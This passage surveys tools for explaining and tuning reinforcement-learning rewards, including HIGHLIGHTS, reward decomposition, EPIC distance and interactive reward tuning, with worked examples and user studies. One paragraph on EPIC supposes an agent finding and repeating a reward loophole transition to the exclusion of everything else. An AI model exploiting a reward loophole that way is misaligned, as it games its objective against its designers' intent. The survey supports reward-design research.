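Mishra and colleagues tested PolicyExplainer with ten computer science graduate students who had little or no experience of reinforcement learning. Each student used PolicyExplainer and an earlier method that gives answers as text, in an order that varied between students. With each method, they studied nine answers about a simulated taxi and told the experimenter when they thought they understood.

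| Question | PolicyExplainer, mean time | Text, mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | 39.7 s | 97.8 s |
| Why not? | 58.5 s | 86.9 s |
| When? | 56.2 s | 55.8 s |

The times for text are unreliable because several students gave up. But on a seven-point scale, every student rated PolicyExplainer 6 or 7 for ease of understanding, and nobody rated the text that highly. All ten preferred the visual version. However, the text method listed every condition, while PolicyExplainer gave short answers, so brevity may account for much of the difference.

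The students reported more trust in the agent with PolicyExplainer, and all ten found the box-carrying robot the most interesting case because the answers explained its odd behaviour. Nobody checked whether they had understood correctly. Such explanations can help someone designing a reward, but they are also a risk because a clear rule can make a faulty policy seem reasonable. Three HIV researchers who tried the tool on a drug-treatment policy also liked it, and one asked whether the agent could adapt to a physician's response, but PolicyExplainer has no control for this.

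The method also needs a manageable list of states. The HIV problem is continuous, so Mishra and colleagues reduced it to 568 important states, and the rules describe only those. *ORCAID* (2026) instead divides the states of a continuous problem into regions and approximates the policy in each with a linear formula. In its interactive tool, the user poses a simulated robot by hand and immediately sees which region and formula apply. The formula shows how the action varies with the robot's position and speed, but like PolicyExplainer's rules, it doesn't show what the agent gains by acting that way.

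### The same policy under altered dynamics

A designer can also learn about a policy by changing the environment it runs in. In *DynamicsExplorer*, He, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied a robot arm that tilts a circular maze to roll a ball from the outer ring to the centre. They had trained the policy in simulation at one friction value, but the real maze's friction was unknown. They therefore ran the policy without retraining from 12 starting positions at each of 10 friction values, from zero to twice the training value.

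DynamicsExplorer groups similar paths among the 120 runs and draws each group as a shaded region on the maze. A linked chart shows each group's friction, distance, duration and speed. Two kinds of failure stood out: the ball got stuck in an outer ring at higher friction, and it rolled past a gate at lower friction, mainly when it started in the top right corner. The expert who developed the policy expected low friction to cause overshooting but was surprised that the starting position mattered.

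That discovery reduced the training needed to fix the policy. Another 300 steps with the ball always in the top right corner removed the overshooting, whereas random starting positions needed around 10,000 more steps. All of this took place in simulation, and the only user feedback came from that same expert.

He and colleagues also displayed the network's internal memory. They selected the part that differed most just before an overshoot and searched all runs for similar patterns. The six closest matches all overshot near the same gate. Elsewhere they could link memory patterns to particular places in the maze, but they found no general rule.

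These tests show how robust a policy is, but they are easily misread as showing what the reward favours. In the puddle world, suppose a designer trains an agent with a safe puddle and then gives the puddle a 20% chance of ending the episode. The trained agent still walks through it, for an expected return of 5.2, although going round would return 6. An agent trained with the danger would go round under the same reward, so the first agent's choice is not evidence that the reward undervalues safety.

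The designer also has to choose which conditions to vary. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) automates part of this choice with REACT, which uses an evolutionary search to find starting states that lead the policy into varied behaviour. REACT changes only the starting state and sometimes the goal, so it wouldn't reveal that a policy performs poorly when friction is low.

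### Clips of important moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, took the simpler approach of making a short video. Their algorithm watches the agent play and keeps the moments when its choice matters most, according to the gap between its best and worst action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In experiments, HIGHLIGHTS processed 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 states each. A new moment replaced the least important clip if the new moment scored higher on importance. Because the most important moments can all look alike, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar clip already chosen, which leaves room for less important but different situations.

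The formula is sensitive to a single terrible action. Suppose the four actions in one state are worth 10, 9, 9 and −90, and those in another are worth 10, 2, 2 and 2. The gaps between the best and worst actions are 100 and 8, although any sensible player in the first state would avoid the worst action and choose freely among the other three. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead uses the gap between the best and second-best actions, which is 1 in the first state and 8 in the second.

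Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826, respectively. In the first experiment, 40 people recruited online watched clips of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Each person saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, clips chosen at random, and clips from the start of play.

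The odds of picking the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, for example, they would do so 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the strongest agent with the weakest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised the odds by a further factor of 4.2 for the two most similar agents, but made no significant difference for the other pairs.

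All three agents had the same reward and differed only in how long they had trained, so the experiments show that selected clips help people recognise incomplete learning. They did not test whether people could spot a wrong reward, and the importance formula may make one harder to spot because it uses the agent's own values.

Suppose a wildfire reward counts only timber and the cost of suppression. A fire that threatens 10,000 units of timber and costs 50 to put out has an importance of 9,950. A fire that costs the same to put out but threatens a town with no timber has an importance of only 50. Because the reward doesn't count the town, the agent ignores the fire there and the algorithm would leave it out. Amir and Amir recognise that poorly trained agents may overlook important states, and propose combining the judgements of several agents. That wouldn't help here if all the agents had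 trained on the same reward.

The formula can also miss a bad habit made up of many low-importance steps. With a checkpoint bonus of 2, the agent in the 20-step grid world visits the checkpoint eight times and then goes to the goal. Early on, a wrong turn loses it at most one visit, so the importance is 2. When the agent is one step from the goal with one step left, the importance is 10. A short clip of that moment would show only a successful arrival. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a similar tendency in Pac-Man, where the agent was right beside the food in the most important states of a food-eating task.

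Newer systems let viewers choose which behavior to see. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) introduces ASQ-IT, which turns a user's description of a sequence of events into a logical formula and retrieves the clips that match. In the paper's evaluation, ASQ-IT worked better than fixed summaries for debugging. But a user has to suspect a behavior, such as the agent visiting the checkpoint twice, before searching for it.

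*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) replaces the clips with a summary written by a language model, which 75.5% of participants preferred to summaries based on demonstrations. However, preference is weak evidence of understanding. Amir and Amir had already found that people's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy, and suggested that viewers of a short summary don't know what it left out.

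### Asking viewers to name the goal

To test whether people can recognise a reward from behaviour, *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes training one policy for each of several reward functions, showing people an explanation of one policy, and asking what the agent is trying to achieve. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) ran such a test with 100 participants and Pac-Man agents. Participants' accuracy was unrelated to their ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood, and only very weakly related to their confidence.

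Identifying an agent's goal is closer to a reward designer's problem than rating an explanation or choosing the stronger player, but the tasks still differ. Participants knew they had to identify the goal, whereas a designer already has one in mind and may read it into whatever the agent does. A designer can guard against this by writing down what they expect the agent to do in a few new situations before running it, because a wrong prediction is harder to explain away than an odd moment in a video.

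## Displays and explanations of the reward function itself

A designer who wrote the reward function can read its formula instead of guessing the reward from a video. But the formula gives only the reward or penalty for each event, such as stepping in a puddle, and not how much of each the agent expects to collect after choosing one action over another.

### One action value per reward term

An ordinary action value is a single number. If an agent in a racing game swerves, its action values show that it prefers swerving, but not whether it was avoiding an obstacle or taking a shorter line to the finish. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train the agent to keep a separate action value for each reward term $c$. The overall value is their sum, and the difference between two actions splits up in the same way:

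$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

In the original puddle world, the agent at the start chooses between a short route through the puddle and a long dry one. Its values split into three terms:

| Reward term | Short route | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Step costs | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| Puddle | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | +1 |

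The display draws the differences as bars, which show that the agent crosses the puddle to save steps and that the goal doesn't affect the choice. The bars also show that the puddle penalty would have to grow from 1 to more than 2 to outweigh the step penalties and change the choice.

That forecast assumes the agent will behave after the choice as it does now. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.9 each time it visits the checkpoint. The step penalties favour going straight to the goal by 1, and the bonus favours a detour by 0.9, so the designer can correctly predict that a bonus above 1 will bring the agent to the checkpoint. But the bars don't show that the agent will then visit it eight times.

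A reward with a dozen terms produces too many bars to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also compute a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose one action has advantages of +4, +3 and +1 over another, and disadvantages of −5 and −1, which total 6. The display keeps the +4 and the +3, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the disadvantages. It also keeps the −5, which is enough to show that neither advantage would suffice alone. It omits the +1 and the −1, which is risky if one of them is a safety term with too small a weight.

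The bars are accurate only if the underlying values are. An earlier method, HRA, trained each term's value as if the agent would go on to do whatever was best for that term. In a small grid with gold and treasure, an HRA agent standing directly below the treasure walked into a wall until the episode ended. The bars showed that the agent expected extra gold from every move except the one that took the treasure. HRA estimated the gold as if the agent would fetch it next and the treasure as if the agent would still take it, so the sum of the two made waiting look best. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by first finding the best action for the total reward, then updating every term's value as if the agent will take that action. They prove that the separate values then converge to the correct ones when the agent stores them in a table. Their neural network version has no such proof, but it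 came close to the exact values in this grid.

They also examined Lunar Lander, where the reward gives 100 points for a safe landing, subtracts 100 for a crash, penalizes fuel use and includes several shaping terms for speed, angle and distance to the pad. The agent landed well, but to the researchers' surprise, the bars showed that the shaping terms governed almost all of its decisions, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. This is evidence that the shaping was not neutral. Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, so its bars should cancel when a designer compares two actions. If they don't, either the shaping can change the best policy or the value estimates are wrong.

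Some estimates can also be checked without judgement, because a term that only subtracts points can't have a positive value. The HRA agent nevertheless gave some penalties very large positive values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, whose early steps produced small positive errors that later updates amplified. The fault would probably not have been visible in the total value. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy and a value estimate together, and uses it to diagnose why learning fails.

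### Do reward bars help people?

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants of the map each turn. The reward had six terms, for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

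One group saw reward bars for each possible attack. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affect the agent's estimates. A third saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's attack. They then saw what it did and, except in the control group, an explanation. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these against a rubric.

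| Comparison of written descriptions | Result |
|---|---|
| Bars and maps against neither | better with both, p = 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars against everyone who didn't | better with bars, p = 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw maps against everyone who didn't | somewhat better with maps, p = 0.086 |

Only the group with both displays scored significantly better than the control group, so the pooled result for bars comes partly from people who also had the maps.

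Predictions did not improve in the same way, and no group became more accurate as the session went on. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, every group did worse than random guessing. On three of the decisions, people with both displays were the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. People with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Some of them tried to consider everything they had seen, while one control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health.

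For someone debugging an agent, the most useful result is that the reward bars revealed a fault that the agent's behaviour concealed. The agent never seemed to attack its own side unless it had no alternative, but the bars showed that it expected heavy losses from friendly damage even when it attacked enemies. It had learned its values while making random exploratory moves, some of which hit friendly forts, and the values still included those accidents after the exploration stopped. Eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the reward bars. They were only a small minority of those who saw the bars, so a team can't count on one reviewer to spot such a fault.

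Anderson and colleagues asked people to explain an agent, not to judge whether its reward was right. Bars may help people judge the reward when an existing term has the wrong weight, but they don't show a goal that the designer forgot to include.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* found that reward decomposition bars were generally more useful than HIGHLIGHTS video clips for identifying what an agent prioritised, but the clips added to people's understanding when the agents' preferences differed only slightly.

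### Simplifying a learned reward

Decomposition requires a reward with meaningful terms, which learned rewards often lack. A neural network trained on demonstrations or people's preference comparisons outputs a reward for each step but no explanation of it. In a small grid, a designer can colour every cell by its reward, but the colours may mislead because two rewards with the same optimal policy can look entirely different.

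Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore look for a simpler reward that is equivalent to the learned one. They add potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and search for the potential $\Phi$ that makes the result easiest to read:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \text{cost}\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big)$$

The cost function can penalise nonzero rewards, which favours a sparse plot with a few coloured cells, or abrupt changes in reward, which favours a smooth plot.

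A hypothetical corridor shows how this helps and where it can go wrong. The agent starts in cell A and moves through B and C to the goal, with $\gamma = 0.9$. All three rewards in the table are equivalent under potential-based shaping, and the best policy under each is to walk straight to the goal.

| Move | Sparse reward | Reward with irregular shaping | Reward shaped by the optimal values |
|---|---|---|---|
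| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| B to C | 0 | −3.2 | 0 |
| C to goal | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B back to A | 0 | −5 | −0.17 |
| C back to B | 0 | 2.5 | −0.19 |

A designer who saw only the irregular version might conclude that it rewards reaching B and punishes reaching the goal, but the sparse version makes the purpose obvious. In their own grid world, Jenner and Gleave started with a reward of 1 on a goal square and obscured it with shaping based on the distance to the goal, and then with random shaping. Each time, their method recovered a plot close to the original. It also worked on a reward that favoured a particular path.

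But the reward function with the smallest total isn't always the one with the most natural description. In the corridor, the sizes of the rewards add up to 1 for the sparse version, 16.2 for the irregular one and 0.36 for the one shaped by the optimal values. A search that minimised this sum would return the last, which a reader might describe as "don't turn back" instead of "reach the goal". Both descriptions fit the optimal policy here, but "don't turn back" mentions no destination, so a designer checking for the right goal would have to work it out. It makes sense to try more than one measure and compare the plots.

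Jenner and Gleave chose grid worlds, which they acknowledge are unrealistic, because a plot can show the whole reward. No plot can do this for a robot arm with a dozen joint angles, however simple the reward is, so designers need to look at examples for problems like this.

### Changing the behaviour to see how the score changes

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner et al., 2024) defines a counterfactual explanation of a reward as a partial trajectory and an altered version of it, with the average reward that the learned function gives to each. Suppose a robot carrying a cup past a vase scores 0.6 per step, and an altered version with a wider path scores 0.4. The designer learns that the reward favours the closer path, and can ask whether the vase played any part in the training data.

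Partial trajectories can show whether the reward encourages a sequence of moves, and the agent could actually perform them. Editing a single state, for example by moving the vase, can't show the effect of a sequence and might produce a state that is impossible to reach. Wehner and colleagues show one alternative for each original so that a user has time to look at more originals.

Average rewards can mislead when the two pieces differ in length, because the agent maximises the sum of rewards. In the puddle world with a bonus of 2 for the first checkpoint visit only, going straight to the goal earns 7 points in 4 steps, an average of 1.75. Visiting the checkpoint on the way earns 8 points in 6 steps, an average of 1.33. An undiscounted agent would visit the checkpoint, but a person comparing the averages would predict that it goes straight to the goal.

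A pair of trajectories shows which behavior the learned function scores higher but not where that preference came from. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) traces a high score for a language model's response back to the preference comparisons in the training data. It represents the response and the comparisons as lists of numbers, then looks for comparisons close to the response, or a weighted mix of comparisons that reproduces it. If the closest comparison is far away, the explanation can be inaccurate. A mix can match the response better, but several mixes may match it equally well, so the comparisons the method identifies aren't necessarily the only ones responsible.

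### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed the EPIC distance, which compares two rewards directly, such as versions from before and after an edit, without training a policy on either. Training a policy on each and comparing the results is slow, and a difference between the policies might come from the training rather than from the rewards.

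The calculation starts by choosing distributions from which to sample states and actions. EPIC then converts each reward to a standard form that contains no trace of shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for leaving state $s$ with a random action to a random next state. EPIC's correction adds $\gamma m(s') - m(s)$ and a constant to the reward, so it is a form of shaping with $m$ as the potential. If the reward was already shaped with a potential $\Phi$, then $m$ contains $-\Phi$ plus a constant, so the correction cancels the earlier shaping. Jenner and Gleave search for a version of the reward that people can read, whereas EPIC only needs one that is the same for all shaped copies.

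Next, EPIC samples many transitions and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards. It converts this to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

EPIC converts a correlation of 1 to a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.98 to 0.1, and a correlation of −1 to the maximum distance of 1. Correlation ignores scale and constant offsets, so rewards that differ only in these ways have zero distance. EPIC also assigns zero distance to rewards that differ only in shaping. Gleave and colleagues found that two alternative measures wrongly treated some of these equivalent rewards as different.

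They also proved that the distance limits regret, the return a designer loses by optimising one reward when the other is correct. The agent can still behave differently under two rewards that are a small distance apart. For example, puddle penalties of 1.9 and 2.1 give almost identical reward functions but different routes. The loss is small, though, because with a penalty of 2.1, crossing returns 5.9 and going round returns 6.

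A small distance between two rewards can also hide a serious loophole. Suppose two rewards, already in standard form, agree everywhere except on one transition in 10,000, where one gives an extra 10 points. If ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is about 0.995 and the distance only 0.05. An agent that found a way to repeat the loophole transition might do nothing else. The guarantee still holds, but its limit on the loss must be loose enough to allow for this, so a designer can't read 0.05 as "5% worse". Two rewards at a small non-zero distance can also be hackable, as Skalse and colleagues define the term.

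Adding a constant to the reward could change the agent's route in the puddle world, where the agent can end the episode, although *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists this among the changes that preserve the best policy. If a tool samples only the steps before the episode ends, the EPIC distance between the original and edited rewards is zero.

Conversely, a large distance doesn't prove that the behaviour will change. EPIC ignores the dynamics, so it may count differences between rewards for jumps that no agent could make. This matters more for learned rewards, because the standard form requires the reward for moving from a state to a randomly chosen one, which in a maze could mean passing through several walls. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned function isn't trained on such moves and may give them inaccurate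 rewards.

Gleave and colleagues found that the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform, even in environments they hadn't used to learn the reward. A designer usually has no true reward to compare against, so EPIC is more practical for checking whether an edit was cosmetic, or whether two training runs on the same human judgements produced similar rewards.

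### How much of a reward to show

The remaining problem is how much detail people can use. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared a broad range of explanations for rewards with different numbers of features. Direct information about the reward helped people at every level of complexity, but showing all or nearly all of it was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding better than anything except direct information, and were associated with a lower workload when rewards were complex.

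In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) then varied the amount of detail systematically. Their explanations were heat maps that grouped the squares of a 5-by-5 grid into between one and eight regions. They calculated each map's complexity, which is how many bits of information the grouping keeps about the individual squares, and its distortion, which is the average squared error of predicting each square's reward from its region.

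If four squares have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.6 and −1, grouping the two positive squares together and the two negative squares together gives a distortion of 0.025. Grouping 1 with −1 and 0.8 with −0.6 gives 0.745. Only the first map is useful, although both have two equal regions and therefore the same complexity, one bit.

After seeing a map, participants took two tests of understanding. In the ranking test, they put features in order of importance. Their score was the number of pairwise rankings their order shared with the true order, divided by the number of distinct pairwise rankings across both orders. For example, if the true order is A, B, C, someone who answers A, C, B shares two of four distinct rankings and scores 0.5. In the path test, they drew the best route they could find. A route that earns 5 scores 0.75 if the worst possible route earns −10 and the best earns 10. Participants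 also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt.

The researchers ran the study online with 51 people on the grid and 47 on a version in which the reward depended on colours. They excluded a few participants from each group. The table gives rank correlations, where −1 or +1 means a perfect relationship.

| Reward shown | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
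|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, rewards falling with distance from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23, not significant |
| Colours, continuous reward | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24, not significant |
| Colours, reward in steps | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18, not significant |

When the researchers combined each pair of scenarios and allowed for differences between participants, more complex maps were associated with a higher workload on both tasks. The evidence that lower distortion improves the ranking score is strong throughout. The path test is closer to a designer's problem, because people must work out what behaviour a reward favours, but its colour results are much less encouraging. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that some people found the best path by luck. They also note that the grid maps covered the same squares on which people planned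 their routes, whereas the colour maps were separate from the planning area, so people had to translate between the two. A tool can avoid this translation by drawing the reward directly on the landscape or maze where the agent acts.

The researchers generated the best of these maps from the true reward, so the groupings matched what people needed to know. Many designers won't have that advantage. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, a thesis covering this series of experiments, Sanneman (2023) also varied the number of simultaneous tasks and the number of agents. She reports the same trade-off between complete information and workload, and stresses that an abstraction's usefulness depends on the domain, context and user.

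Later studies complicate the finding that direct information works. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants chose between reward functions, and 55% of those who saw only the functions did no better than random at picking those that led to better policies. Several complained that the functions were hard to interpret. Workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 when participants also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with a person's ranking of behaviours. The results are compatible with Sanneman and Shah's, since a person can learn the weights in a reward and still not foresee what policy will result from optimising it.

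Two studies from 2026 showed people much less, telling them which feature of the reward a robot was uncertain about. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people taught a robot by answering preference comparisons. The explanation made teaching easier, improved their reported understanding and lowered their workload, but they did not feel better able to express what they wanted. Their rankings of the four versions of the system did not differ significantly. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

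*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) used demonstrations instead of comparisons and found no significant difference in workload. Average scores were 25.6 with the explanation and 28.1 without guidance. The explanation helped the robot recover the right reward when the learning algorithm also gave more weight to the named features. But people's demonstrations became more variable on the features that the robot had not named, probably because people paid less attention to those features. If the robot is confident but wrong about one of them, the explanation draws people's attention away from the feature that needs correcting.

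## Tuning rewards by choosing among displayed behaviours

Judging an agent's behaviour is often easier than predicting it from reward weights. Someone who doesn't know how much reward to give for an upright posture can usually tell which of two videos shows the better walk. Several tools therefore work in the opposite direction from MDPvis. They show the user many behaviours and infer a reward from the ones the user chooses.

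If a designer has already written the reward terms, only the weights are unknown. Otherwise, the tool can learn the whole reward from the user's choices, usually as a neural network called a reward model. Developers also use such models to train language models.

### What one choice reveals

In the original puddle world, the short route returns $8 - p$ for a puddle penalty of $p$, and the dry route returns 6. A designer who watches both and prefers the short route has shown that $p$ should be below 2, but the choice is equally consistent with every value between 0 and 2. To narrow the range, the tool has to show a different pair of routes, for instance on a map where the dry route takes only two extra steps and returns 7. The choice there shows whether $p$ should be above or below 1.

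People also make mistakes, so a tool should treat a choice as evidence and not as proof. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Reward Tuning*, use a common model of fallible choice, the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of picking option $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta R(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R(j)}}$$

Here $R(i)$ is the return of option $i$ under the weights the person has in mind, and the sum covers all the options on display. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the option with the highest return. The choice is random when $\beta = 0$, and the person almost always picks that option when $\beta$ is large. With two options, only the difference between their returns matters. This case is the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers use to train reward models from pairwise comparisons.

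If the designer wants a penalty of 1, the short route is better by 1 point. The model predicts that the designer will pick it 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% of the time with $\beta = 5$.

A tool reverses this calculation to infer the penalty from the designer's choice. If it initially assigns equal probability to penalties of 1 and 3, and the designer picks the short route, the odds become 2.7 to 1 in favour of the lower penalty when $\beta$ is 1, but 148 to 1 when $\beta$ is 5. A tool that assumes too high a $\beta$ will therefore treat a careless click as nearly conclusive evidence.

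Choices alone can't separate $\beta$ from the scale of the reward, because doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A tool therefore has to fix the scale, which Shi and colleagues do by limiting the length of the weight vector to 1.

### A map of behaviours

The usual way to collect choices is pairwise comparison, in which the software shows two behaviours and the user picks one, over and over. Shi and colleagues object that users have little control over which pairs they see, so they keep judging uninteresting ones. Users also never learn how a pair relates to everything else the agent could do. Interactive Reward Tuning gives them an overview instead, in five steps:

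1. The software trains one policy on many random weight settings. The policy's behaviour depends on the weights it receives, so it can follow a new setting without retraining.
2. The software samples a set of weights, runs the policy under each, and records the rollouts.
3. It measures how different the rollouts are and draws each one as a dot on a map, with similar rollouts close together.
4. The user selects groups of dots, examines the behaviour, and narrows the range of weights. The software can then sample again from the narrower range.
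5. Once the user has settled on weights, the software fine-tunes the policy for them.

Each dot carries the weights that produced it, so a user who finds a good behaviour can read its weights directly.

The software compares rollouts using dynamic time warping, which allows for differences in timing. Suppose a joint's angle is 0, 0, 1, 2 over four frames of one rollout and 0, 1, 2, 2 in another, where the joint makes the same movement slightly earlier. The two differ by a total of 2 when compared frame by frame. Dynamic time warping can match one frame to several frames of the other rollout, which reduces the difference to 0. This helps if the user cares about the shape of a movement, but if the user wants a robot that reacts quickly, the map may put quick and slow robots in the same place.

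The software then uses t-SNE, an algorithm that arranges the dots on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay close. t-SNE doesn't keep larger distances to scale, so the gap between two clusters is a poor guide to how different their behaviours are.

When the user draws a box around some dots, a parallel coordinates plot shows their weights, with one axis per weight. A second view plays sample videos and charts the observations, actions and rewards over time, with a band on each chart covering the selected rollouts. If the bands are narrow, the rollouts are alike and a few videos probably represent them all. Otherwise, the user needs to look more closely. For a single rollout, the user can also select a stretch of time and see key frames, with bar charts of the actions and rewards at each one.

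### Finding the weights for the splits

Shi and colleagues demonstrate the tool on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, which they want to do the splits. The reward has four terms:

| Term | What it rewards | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | a wide angle between the thighs | 0.2 |
| $r_2$ | a body close to the ground | 0.4 |
| $r_3$ | straight legs | 0.3 |
| $r_4$ | a straight torso | 0.2 |

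The map shows two clusters. The user starts with the larger one, where the robot keeps its body straight and falls down. The bands are narrow, so the user can dismiss the whole cluster after a few videos. The weight plot shows that these rollouts come from settings that favour $r_3$ and $r_4$, so the robot may be falling because the policy overemphasises keeping straight.

In the other cluster, the weights favour $r_1$ and $r_2$ and the robot attempts the splits. The bands are wider because the attempts fail in different ways. In some, the robot tips over at the end and its torso lands on the ground, and in others its legs stay bent. The user can spot both faults in the charts without watching every video, because the torso's height falls close to 0 when the robot tips over and the joint angles stay away from 0 when the legs are bent. The user filters out the rollouts with these faults, looks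 at the few that remain one by one, and arrives at the weights in the table.

These weights would have been hard to guess from the clusters. Straight legs got a larger weight than a wide angle between the thighs, although the user had rejected the larger cluster partly because it overvalued straightness. The charts also let the user select behaviours by the torso's height at the end of the rollout, which isn't part of the reward. A designer editing the weights directly would have had to find values that happened to produce a suitable height.

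The method relies on a policy that is optimal for every weight setting. If the shared policy has learned some settings poorly, the user may reject good weights because of bad training. Fine-tuning comes too late to correct this, since it happens only after the user has chosen a setting. A user could guard against this by also fine-tuning the policy on one or two rejected settings that should have worked.

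### An evaluation without people

Shi and colleagues tested the efficiency of this search with simulated users and data. They placed 200 random points on a plane, each representing a behaviour, and chose one at random as the user's ideal. They scored each search as 1 minus the normalised distance between the ideal point and the point where the search ended. They repeated this 50 times for each setting.

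The simulated user of Interactive Reward Tuning repeatedly compared two clusters and moved into the one with the higher average. Of three other simulated users, one gave pairwise comparisons, one ranked a growing list, and one picked a favourite and sorted the rest into clusters. Shi and colleagues modelled the users' errors with the Boltzmann model, using $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, and with a noisy model, in which the user can't distinguish options with nearly equal returns. The table shows average scores after about 15 queries.

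| Method | Noisy user | Boltzmann user |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Reward Tuning | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.929 | 0.904 |
| Clustering | 0.934 | 0.919 |
| Ranking | 0.932 | 0.914 |

The new method's final distance from the ideal was about a third smaller than pairwise comparison's for the noisy user and about 70% smaller for the Boltzmann user, although the scores themselves look close together.

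However, the test used no robot, videos or human participants, and its set-up favours a search by clusters. The simulated user's preferences were distances on the map, so points close together were always almost equally good. In real use, neighbouring points can differ in exactly the way the user cares about. With a perfect map, a search by halves is bound to be fast, since eight choices would reduce 200 points to one if every split were even.

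The number of queries also understates the user's work. A pairwise query involves judging two behaviours, but the first cluster query could involve judging the average quality of two groups of 100. The simulated user had both averages, with some error, whereas a real user would have to watch a sample from each group and estimate the averages.

Even when cluster averages are accurate, a user who follows them can miss the best behaviour. If three behaviours in one cluster score 0.6 each and three in another score 0.95, 0.3 and 0.2, the first cluster has the higher average but the second contains the best behaviour. The user in the splits example did better by choosing the cluster with promising attempts, though most were flawed. The simulation did not model a person's ability to spot promise, which is one of the main arguments for the tool.

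### Comparing groups to train a reward model

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the handwritten terms with a reward model learned from people's choices. The software trains the policy on that model, generates new clips from the improved policy, and asks for more choices. Teaching a simulated robot something as simple as walking forward takes more than 700 pairwise comparisons.

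The interface has two linked views. The exploration view arranges one-second clips in a tree, which the software builds by grouping the most similar clips and then grouping those groups. It draws the tree as concentric rings. The innermost segments are single clips and segments further out are larger groups, so the user can select a whole group with one click. Coloured lines across the middle connect clips the user has compared, and grey lines mark suggested comparisons. The display hides the model's predicted rewards so that they don't influence the user.

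The comparison view plays the two selected groups of clips side by side. The user can remove a clip that doesn't belong or move it to the other group, and then chooses the group that is closer to the desired behaviour.

The software turns each verdict into pairs for training the reward model. For groups of $m$ and $n$ clips, it draws $\max(m,n)$ pairs and uses every clip at least once. Groups of 8 and 5 clips give 8 of the 40 possible pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues tried using every possible pair, as the earlier system CLRVis had done, but the policies often got stuck in local optima.

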